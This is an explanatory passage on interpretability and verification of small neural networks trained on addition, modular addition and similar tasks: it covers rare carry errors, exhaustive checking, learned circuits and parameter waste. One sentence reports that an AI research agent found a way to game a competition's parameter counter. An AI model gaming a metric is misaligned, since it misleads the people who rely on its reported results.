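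The best-documented example is the Neural GPU, an early design that passes its input through the same layers as many times as the input has symbols. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) reported that it learned binary addition and kept working on numbers much longer than those in training. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) confirmed that trained networks got more than 99 per cent of long random sums right, even when a single wrong digit in 100 counted as a failure. But the binary adders typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 places. In random sums, the chance that a carry that long starts from a given position is about one in a million or less.

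Price and colleagues then trained a decimal adder with 1,121 seeds and recorded how long a carry had to be before each network was wrong more than half the time. This limit was between 7 and 9 digits for 94 per cent of the networks. For almost all the rest it was at least 33, and the highest was 112. By the formula above, about one in 240,000 random 100-digit sums has a carry that passes through seven or more columns, so random testing could hardly distinguish the two groups.

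Adding long carries to the training data helped networks carry further, but there was still a limit. Networks trained this way on 20-digit binary addition could usually carry through 20 places but not 30. Retraining with new seeds did not seem to be a better solution. From the distribution of their results, Price and colleagues estimated that it would take 200 million attempts to get a network that could carry through 1,000 digits.

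These failures also affect the evidence that larger networks succeed more often. Price and colleagues counted a seed as successful if its network made errors on less than 1 per cent of longer random tests. Averaged over 13 tasks with about 15 seeds each, the success rate rose from 41 per cent with 24 filters to 53 per cent with 128, and was the same with 256. The larger networks were more reliable by this standard, but an adder that fails on every long carry would also meet it.

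A later study shows how a score can almost exactly match the frequency of the missing cases. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer transformer that can carry through one column whose digits add up to 9 but not through several. For random five-digit sums, there are three columns where a carry could start and still pass through two more, so the share of sums with such a carry is

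$$3 \times 0.45 \times 0.1^2 = 1.35\%.$$

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained a network of this design and counted 12,621 errors in a million questions. The network scored almost 99 per cent without any general method for carrying. As far as these figures show, it failed on nearly all the sums that need such a method, rather than making slips across all sums.

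Quirke and colleagues found that giving that network more practice on hard examples sped up training but did not lower the loss. Adding attention heads did not help either. The smallest design that worked had two layers. The researchers also made 60 per cent of the training questions edge cases, for instance by changing digits so that more columns added up to 9. Of their 15 two-layer addition networks, for numbers of 5 to 15 digits, nine made no errors in a million questions, but the network for 14-digit numbers made 199 errors.

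If a network answers a million questions without an error, the 95 per cent interval for its error rate still extends to 3.69 errors per million. In random ten-digit sums, a carry that starts in the last column and passes through all the others occurs about once in two billion sums. A network could fail on every such sum and its error rate would still be well inside that interval. These networks were trained on long carries, which makes such a failure less likely, but the test score alone would not rule it out.

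### Ways to check

An exhaustive check leaves no such gap, and the time it takes depends almost entirely on the number of possible inputs. The times below assume a million inputs per second, which is fast but realistic for a small network on modern hardware.

| Task | Possible inputs | Time for an exhaustive check |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting up to six symbols out of five | 19,530 | under a second |
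| Counting up to seven symbols out of six | 335,922 | under a second |
| Fifteen brackets of two types | about 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| Adding two five-digit numbers | 10 billion | 3 hours |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | $10^{20}$ | 3 million years |

The method therefore becomes impractical somewhere between five-digit and ten-digit addition. Sometimes the network's design lets the method cover larger inputs. In the one-step Game of Life, for example, checking 512 windows is enough for boards of any size. A transformer offers no such guarantee for addition, because any digit of its answer may depend on every digit of the input.

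A logic solver can search for errors without testing every input. Lee and colleagues translated each network and the definition of its task into logical conditions, then used the solver Z3 to search for an input on which the network violates the definition. Running the program on any input Z3 finds shows whether the error is real. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the proof covers the whole domain, provided that the translation is faithful and the definition is complete. Their definition of the ranking task left out the order of tied symbols, so such a proof would not have shown that the program was right.

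On these tasks, the solver was better at finding errors than at proving there were none. It found the seven 4s and wrong answers for strings of 15 brackets. But on the equal-counts program (the harder counting variant), it took 100 minutes to check just the 46,656 sequences of six symbols. That is about eight sequences per second, far slower than running the program on them. A solver saves time only if it can rule out large groups of inputs at once, and here it evidently could not. Even the direct check that replaced the solver stopped at seven symbols, although the program's training data included sequences of eight.

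Tests that target rare structure need far fewer examples than random tests. All 42 errors of the sibling counting network lay among the 222 sequences in which a symbol occurs six or seven times, so a test of those 222 would have found every one. For addition, a tester can generate a few thousand sums for each length of carry. If a network makes no errors on 3,000 sums with a carry through nine columns, its error rate on such sums is probably below 0.1 per cent. A random sample would need trillions of sums to support the same conclusion.

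Several studies have used such tests or the same idea in training:

- *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) sorted the errors of transformers on 20-digit sums, which were longer than the sums in training. Almost all the errors occurred in sums with at least three carries, two of them in neighbouring columns.
- Zhao and colleagues, in *Shattered Compositionality*, took adders that scored above 97 per cent on random sums and tested them on sums with the largest possible carry in every column. The adders remained generally accurate, but less so as the number of addends grew from two to four.
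- Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, noted that a random pair of numbers below 1,000 has only a 0.01 per cent chance of consisting of two single digits. Training sets with a balanced mix of lengths and carries gave higher accuracy than random ones.

These tests find errors only where someone thinks to look. Long carries are an obvious place, but leading zeros are less obvious. Price and colleagues found Neural GPUs that multiplied random 100-digit numbers almost perfectly and computed 2 × 2 correctly, but got 2 × 2 wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when they were padded this way. Networks trained from different seeds failed on different pairs, so comparing their answers would have revealed these errors, but not the errors on long carries, where all the networks failed.

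A property of the input can sometimes predict errors even outside discrete tasks. Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, trained a transformer to invert matrices and found that one number, which measures how sensitive the inverse is to small changes in the matrix, predicted success or failure in 98 per cent of cases. Researchers can use such a rule to look for more errors, but to find the rule they need a sample that already contains some.

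Only a proof based on the network's mechanism could cover a domain as large as ten-digit addition. The proof would have to show that a method is correct for all inputs and that the network carries out that method on all of them. The first part is easy for addition. Quirke and colleagues describe a method, correct for numbers of any length, that marks each column as "carry", "no carry" or, if its digits add up to 9, "uncertain", and settles the uncertain columns by looking at the columns to their right.

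The second part is much harder, and their evidence for it is experimental. In all 27 of their accurate networks that could add, they found components for every step of the method. In four networks, they also replaced internal values during a calculation. When they changed only the carry that decided a digit, only that digit changed. Their map of a five-digit adder has 48 components, and when they replaced the outputs of the other 104 with averages, the network kept 94 per cent of its accuracy. When they kept 48 randomly chosen components instead, it lost all of its accuracy. The map clearly identifies components that matter, but a description that accounts for 94 per cent of the accuracy can't support a claim about errors rarer than one in 100,000.

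*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) studies a network that adds four-digit numbers. Without its last processing block, the network got the affected digit wrong in every sum that needed a carry there, and adding 1 to that digit by hand corrected every error. This is strong evidence that the block adds the carry. However, there are only about 50 million different sums of this size, so testing them all would take less than a minute and would show whether the network ever makes a mistake. A proof based on how the network works would be most valuable for tasks with too many cases to test, such as ten-digit addition. But the experiments so far show how a network usually works, and they are least likely to catch rare exceptions.

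## Can a network be right and still have learned a wasteful solution?

Yes, and you can't detect the waste from the network's accuracy, because networks of very different sizes can produce identical outputs. If we replace the first unit of the two-unit XOR network with a hundred copies, each with a hundredth of the original's output weight, the network has 101 hidden units but the same output for every input.

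Waste can be measured in at least four ways:

- the number of units or weights that can go without changing the answers
- the number of cases a network stores separately when a rule would cover them (a full table for adding two eight-bit numbers has 65,536 entries)
- the number of partial mechanisms that do the same job
- the ratio of the network's weights to those of the minimal network

Each measure depends on what counts as a fair comparison. In the padded XOR network, we can remove 99 of the copies if we add their output weights to the last copy's, but we can't remove any if every other weight has to stay the same.

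### An adder that works like a converter

In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, Casey Primozic trained networks to add two eight-bit numbers and drop any ninth bit. The smallest network that learned the task had layers of 12, 10 and 8 units and 422 parameters. He had expected it to learn logic gates like those in an ordinary adding circuit, which uses about five gates per column and passes carries from one column to the next. He also thought it might need eight layers to pass a carry through eight columns.

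The network used a different method. In many first-layer units, the weights doubled from each bit to the next, and corresponding bits of the two numbers had matching weights. Such a unit computes a multiple of

$$s = \sum_j 2^j (a_j + b_j),$$

which is the sum as a single quantity. Electronic digital-to-analogue converters turn bits into a voltage in the same way. Carries need no separate step, because two 1s in one column already add as much to $s$ as a single 1 in the next.

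The network then has to turn $s$ back into bits. As $s$ increases, the bit worth $2^i$ switches on or off every $2^i$ steps, so it follows a wave. Primozic's first layer used an activation function he designed, which resembles one period of a flattened sine wave, and its units produced waves with periods such as 4, 8 and 32. The later layers combined and sharpened these waves. For 5 + 3, $s$ is 8. The bit worth 8 is on because it is on for all sums from 8 to 15, and the three lower bits are off.

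With a true sine function, eight units are enough for this method. The value of

$$-\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\,(s+\tfrac12)}{2^i}\right)$$

is positive exactly when bit $i$ of the sum is 1. Each unit has 16 weights and a bias, which makes 136 parameters in total. By this calculation, which is not Primozic's, his network is about three times larger than necessary, although his activation function has only one period and may need more units. His 30 units are still fewer than the 40 or so gates of the ordinary circuit. The solution is more unfamiliar than wasteful, and the wave-shaped activation function probably encouraged it. When he replaced that function with a sine, the network learned much the same method.

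The method requires high precision, which a count of units does not measure. The sums 127 + 0 and 127 + 1 differ by one step out of 510, yet all eight of their bits differ. Each extra bit doubles the precision the unit needs, while logic gates work equally well for numbers of any length. The 32-bit floating-point numbers common in neural networks can represent every whole number exactly only up to about 16.8 million, so one such unit could not reliably hold the sum of two 32-bit integers.

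The claim of perfect accuracy also needs a small qualification, because Primozic tested 32,385 input combinations and there are 65,536 ordered pairs. There are exactly 32,385 ways to choose two different numbers from 255, so the test probably covered each pair in only one order. The weights for the two inputs are not exactly equal, so a correct answer for $a+b$ doesn't guarantee one for $b+a$.

### Equal accuracy, different methods

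In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, where 30 + 40 gives 11. Many of the networks arranged the numbers from 0 to 58 around a circle. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to add with such a circle, and networks using either method reached 100 per cent accuracy.

The "clock" method adds the angles of the two inputs, as people do when they work out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. If each step of 1 turns through an angle $w$, a candidate answer $c$ gets the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. The "pizza" method finds the midpoint between the two inputs and reads the answer from its direction. Its score is

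$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The clock method has to multiply the inputs' coordinates, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

The extra factor in the pizza score is a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the method can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the signal for the worst pairs shrinks to 2.7 per cent of its full strength.

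The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined made up for this with six circles, each with a different step. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right when they kept only one circle, 91.4 per cent with three and 100 per cent with all six. The repetition makes the network less sensitive to small errors, although it looks wasteful if we count partial mechanisms. Under the clock formula with one circle, the correct answer scores only $1-\cos(2\pi/59)$, or about 0.006, higher than the next-best answer, so a network with one circle would need almost perfect weights. With three equally strong circles whose steps are 3, 17 and 44 places, as in this network, the smallest gap is about 1.06.

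Some of the repetition seems unnecessary. Zhong and colleagues also report 99.7 per cent accuracy for three main circles and 16.7 per cent for the three accompanying ones. Without the accompanying circles, the network would therefore get only about ten of the 3,481 possible sums wrong. The researchers suggest that these circles formed early in training to compensate for the weaknesses of the main ones, and that weight decay later shrank them.

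Researchers disagree about whether the "clock" and "pizza" methods are really different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, grouped hidden units by the wave they followed and studied each group as a whole, including groups from two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks. In both the clock and the pizza network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points formed the same filled disc. The researchers conclude that a pure clock doesn't arise in practice.

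*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes what the two networks have in common. A group of units with frequency 15 responds to numbers spaced about 59/15 (roughly four) apart. That leaves a set of evenly spaced candidates, and groups with other spacings narrow them down to one. The method approximates the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, under that theorem, any number from 0 to 11 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4.

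The correct answer's score depended strongly on $a-b$ in one of Zhong and colleagues' two networks and only weakly in the other. Whether the networks use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how detailed a description of an algorithm has to be.

Many accurate networks used no circle. Only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had circular arrangements, and the share was 6 to 12 per cent with two to four layers. These results qualify the statement in *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) that the circle is a robust regularity across studies. When a circle does form, it needs only two dimensions, whereas a standard theory of trained classifiers predicts that 59 possible answers will spread over 58.

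### Long programs for short rules

The transformer programs that Lee and colleagues trained to rank symbols by frequency have over 2,000 lines of Python and 96 learned components. These figures are weak evidence that the network learned a wasteful solution, because the researchers set the number of components before training by choosing four layers, each with 16 attention heads and eight lookup tables. The programs also got many answers wrong, so they are not examples of correct but long solutions.

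The retrained counting network is a better example because it passed an exhaustive check. It has 16 heads and lookup tables in total, but one head that counts matching symbols is enough. If that head finds $n$ matches, the last step can give each answer $c$ the score $cn - c^2/2$, which is highest at $c = n$. The rule doesn't need the other 15 components, though the trained network may use them.

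Hand-written programs can be bulky too. Lee and colleagues' program for ranking uses a lookup table whose size grows roughly as $N^V$, for sequences of length $N$ and an alphabet of $V$ symbols. With six symbols, doubling the length multiplies the table's size by 64. The program needs the table because the network's matching rule can't directly test whether one position comes before another. Their hand-written adder needs two more layers than the numbers have digits. Some of the bulk therefore comes from the available building blocks, and better training would not remove it.

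### When the dense solution is the efficient one

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) tested what a network learns when it has fewer hidden units than outputs. The network received 100 input bits, three of them on, and had to compute the AND of every pair, 4,950 outputs in all. An exact solution gives each pair its own unit, ReLU$(v_i+v_j-1)$, but the network had only 1,000 hidden units, followed by a layer of weights that combined them.

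In the trained network, each hidden unit had only two different input weights, typically near 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and near −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which weight. For any pair of inputs, the units therefore fall into four groups, depending on which weight each of the two inputs has. The table gives each group's output with a bias of 0.05 when all other inputs are off.

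| Pair of inputs | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. Every unit contributes in this way to all 4,950 outputs. When other inputs are on, they disturb the result, but averaging over many units removes most of the disturbance.

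Theorists had proposed a sparse circuit for this problem, in which most input weights are zero. In Newgas's approximate analysis, the dense circuit that the network learned does better when few inputs are on. With $s$ inputs on out of $m$, and $d$ hidden units, the variance of the noise in the dense circuit is proportional to $s^2/d$. Substituting the recommended share of non-zero weights into his formula for the sparse circuit gives roughly $s/(\sqrt{d}\,\log^2 m)$. Quadrupling the number of hidden units therefore cuts the variance to a quarter in the dense circuit but only to a half in the sparse one. The dense circuit's variance also grows faster as more inputs come on, and with ten or more on, training often produced much poorer solutions.

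This result is a good reason not to assume that a learned solution is inefficient because it looks tangled. But even when Newgas gave the network 4,950 units, enough for the exact solution, it kept a dense, noisy method that used all 100 inputs in every unit. Using two inputs per unit would have given perfect answers.

### Tiny networks that resist explanation

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The most studied ones read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. This task is only partly discrete because the inputs are real numbers.

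| Numbers in the sequence | Hidden units | Parameters | Accuracy | Best hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | 100%, same size |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden units |

The smallest network learned a solution that is compact but slightly wrong. It must identify the second largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. The hand-built version stores the first number $x_0$ as ReLU$(x_0)$ and ReLU$(-x_0)$. When $x_1$ arrives, it replaces them with ReLU$(x_1-x_0)$ and ReLU$(x_0-x_1)$, and the larger of these identifies the answer. The trained network does nearly the same, but two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000, so it errs on about one input in 13,000, when the two numbers are almost equal.

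ARC's demanding standard is that an explanation should let someone calculate a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on samples. A handful of operations gave the error rate of the 10-parameter network. For the 32-parameter network, the calculation was about as efficient as sampling, and ARC considers that network more or less understood.

This approach has not yet worked on the 432-parameter network. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do. One approximates the largest number seen so far, leaving out the latest. Most of the other 11 are densely connected to each other. The hand-built version is easier to follow but has 726 parameters, counted the same way. The trained network fits a less accurate solution into fewer units, but no one has fully explained it, so removing waste does not necessarily make a network easier to understand.

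### How much can go after training

Bebchuk and Shavit give an example of a network for Boolean rules that had an accuracy of 97.8 per cent. Pruning the trained network, by deleting all but the largest quarter of its first-layer weights, reduced this to 72.5 per cent. When they reset the remaining weights to their original random values and retrained them, accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent. Three quarters of the first-layer weights were therefore nearly unnecessary, provided the rest could be retrained.

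In a separate comparison, they took networks with an average accuracy of 77.1 per cent and removed half of the first-layer weights, choosing the half whose removal should do the least harm. Accuracy fell only to 76.1 per cent, and further training raised it to 79.0 per cent, less than two standard errors above the full networks' accuracy.

The retrained network depended on its original random values as well as on which connections remained. In the first example, resetting the chosen quarter of the weights to their original values gave 85.6 per cent accuracy before any retraining, because deleting the other weights had left many units close to useful detectors. New random values on the same connections would not normally bring the units that close. The five-unit parity networks of Edelman and colleagues also depended on their original weights.

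A smaller network can still be trained from scratch if someone finds a suitable design. Zarechnev reduced a ten-digit adder from 242 to 57 parameters in twelve steps, training each version from new random weights. Some steps removed obvious waste in the previous version. One row of weights was almost zero, so he removed it, and the ten digits lay on an ellipse within 0.5 per cent of a circle, so he made the curve a circle.

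Inspecting the trained weights did not reliably reveal which ones could be shared, though. Two sets of weights that seemed unrelated still worked when forced to be equal. Sharing one set of scaling weights across the network failed with six-dimensional internal vectors but worked with five. Reliability also depended on the training data. With many more long carries early in training, all three seeds succeeded, compared with about one in ten before. Three successes out of three are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 per cent.

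### Hand-set and trained adders

The smallest hand-set adder is now much smaller than the smallest trained one. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that an AI research agent designed a ten-digit adder with five parameters. The adder works out each carry from the digits it has already written, and it passed all 10,010 of AdderBoard's tests, though those tests are a weak check on rare long carries. Zarechnev's trained network has more than 11 times as many parameters. He attributes its extra parameters, compared with earlier hand-set designs, to scaling weights that seem necessary for training, a richer code for the carry position, and gradual rather than sharp thresholds.

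The ratio depends on how parameters are counted. In its next session, the same agent found a way to game the parameter counter. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a second contest on the same task, run by an investment firm. This contest also counts frozen parameters and most stored constants. Zarechnev's total of 57 leaves out ten fixed numbers in his network. Under this rule, the total would be 67 if those numbers were stored as constants.

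A parameter count also doesn't show how precise each parameter is. The AdderBoard table that Papailiopoulos maintains includes an adder with 36 hand-set parameters that weights digits by powers of ten and uses 64-bit numbers. As in Primozic's adder, a few very precise quantities replace many rough ones. A trained network with more weights may tolerate more error in each, so its extra weights are not all wasted.

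### When waste matters

A network with a few hundred weights takes negligible compute to run, and spare units can be useful during training because they improve the odds of a good start. Waste also does little harm when every input can be tested. There are only 3,481 sums modulo 59, so a network with six circles can be tested on all of them.

Spare capacity becomes a problem when the only evidence is a sample of inputs and outputs. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, studied circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum is large enough. In any circuit with at least two layers, one added gate can detect a single input pattern and reverse the answer there without changing any other answer. With $n$ input bits there are $2^n$ such altered circuits, and each test rules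 out only one. A tester who knows only that the circuit may have a spare gate must therefore try every input. Without the spare gate, some functions need far fewer tests.

They prove a similar result for transformers with one extra attention head and slightly longer internal vectors. The theorem shows what a network with this extra capacity could compute, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a network. In their experiments, some transformers passed extensive checks on binary addition but still made errors on a larger test. A tester who can inspect the weights or run every input avoids this problem.

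Waste can also affect a network's answers on inputs outside the training range. A table of eight-bit sums has no entries for nine-bit numbers, while a rule for carrying applies to both. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every training input can be removed without changing the answers on those inputs, but if it stays, a longer or larger input may activate it and cause errors.
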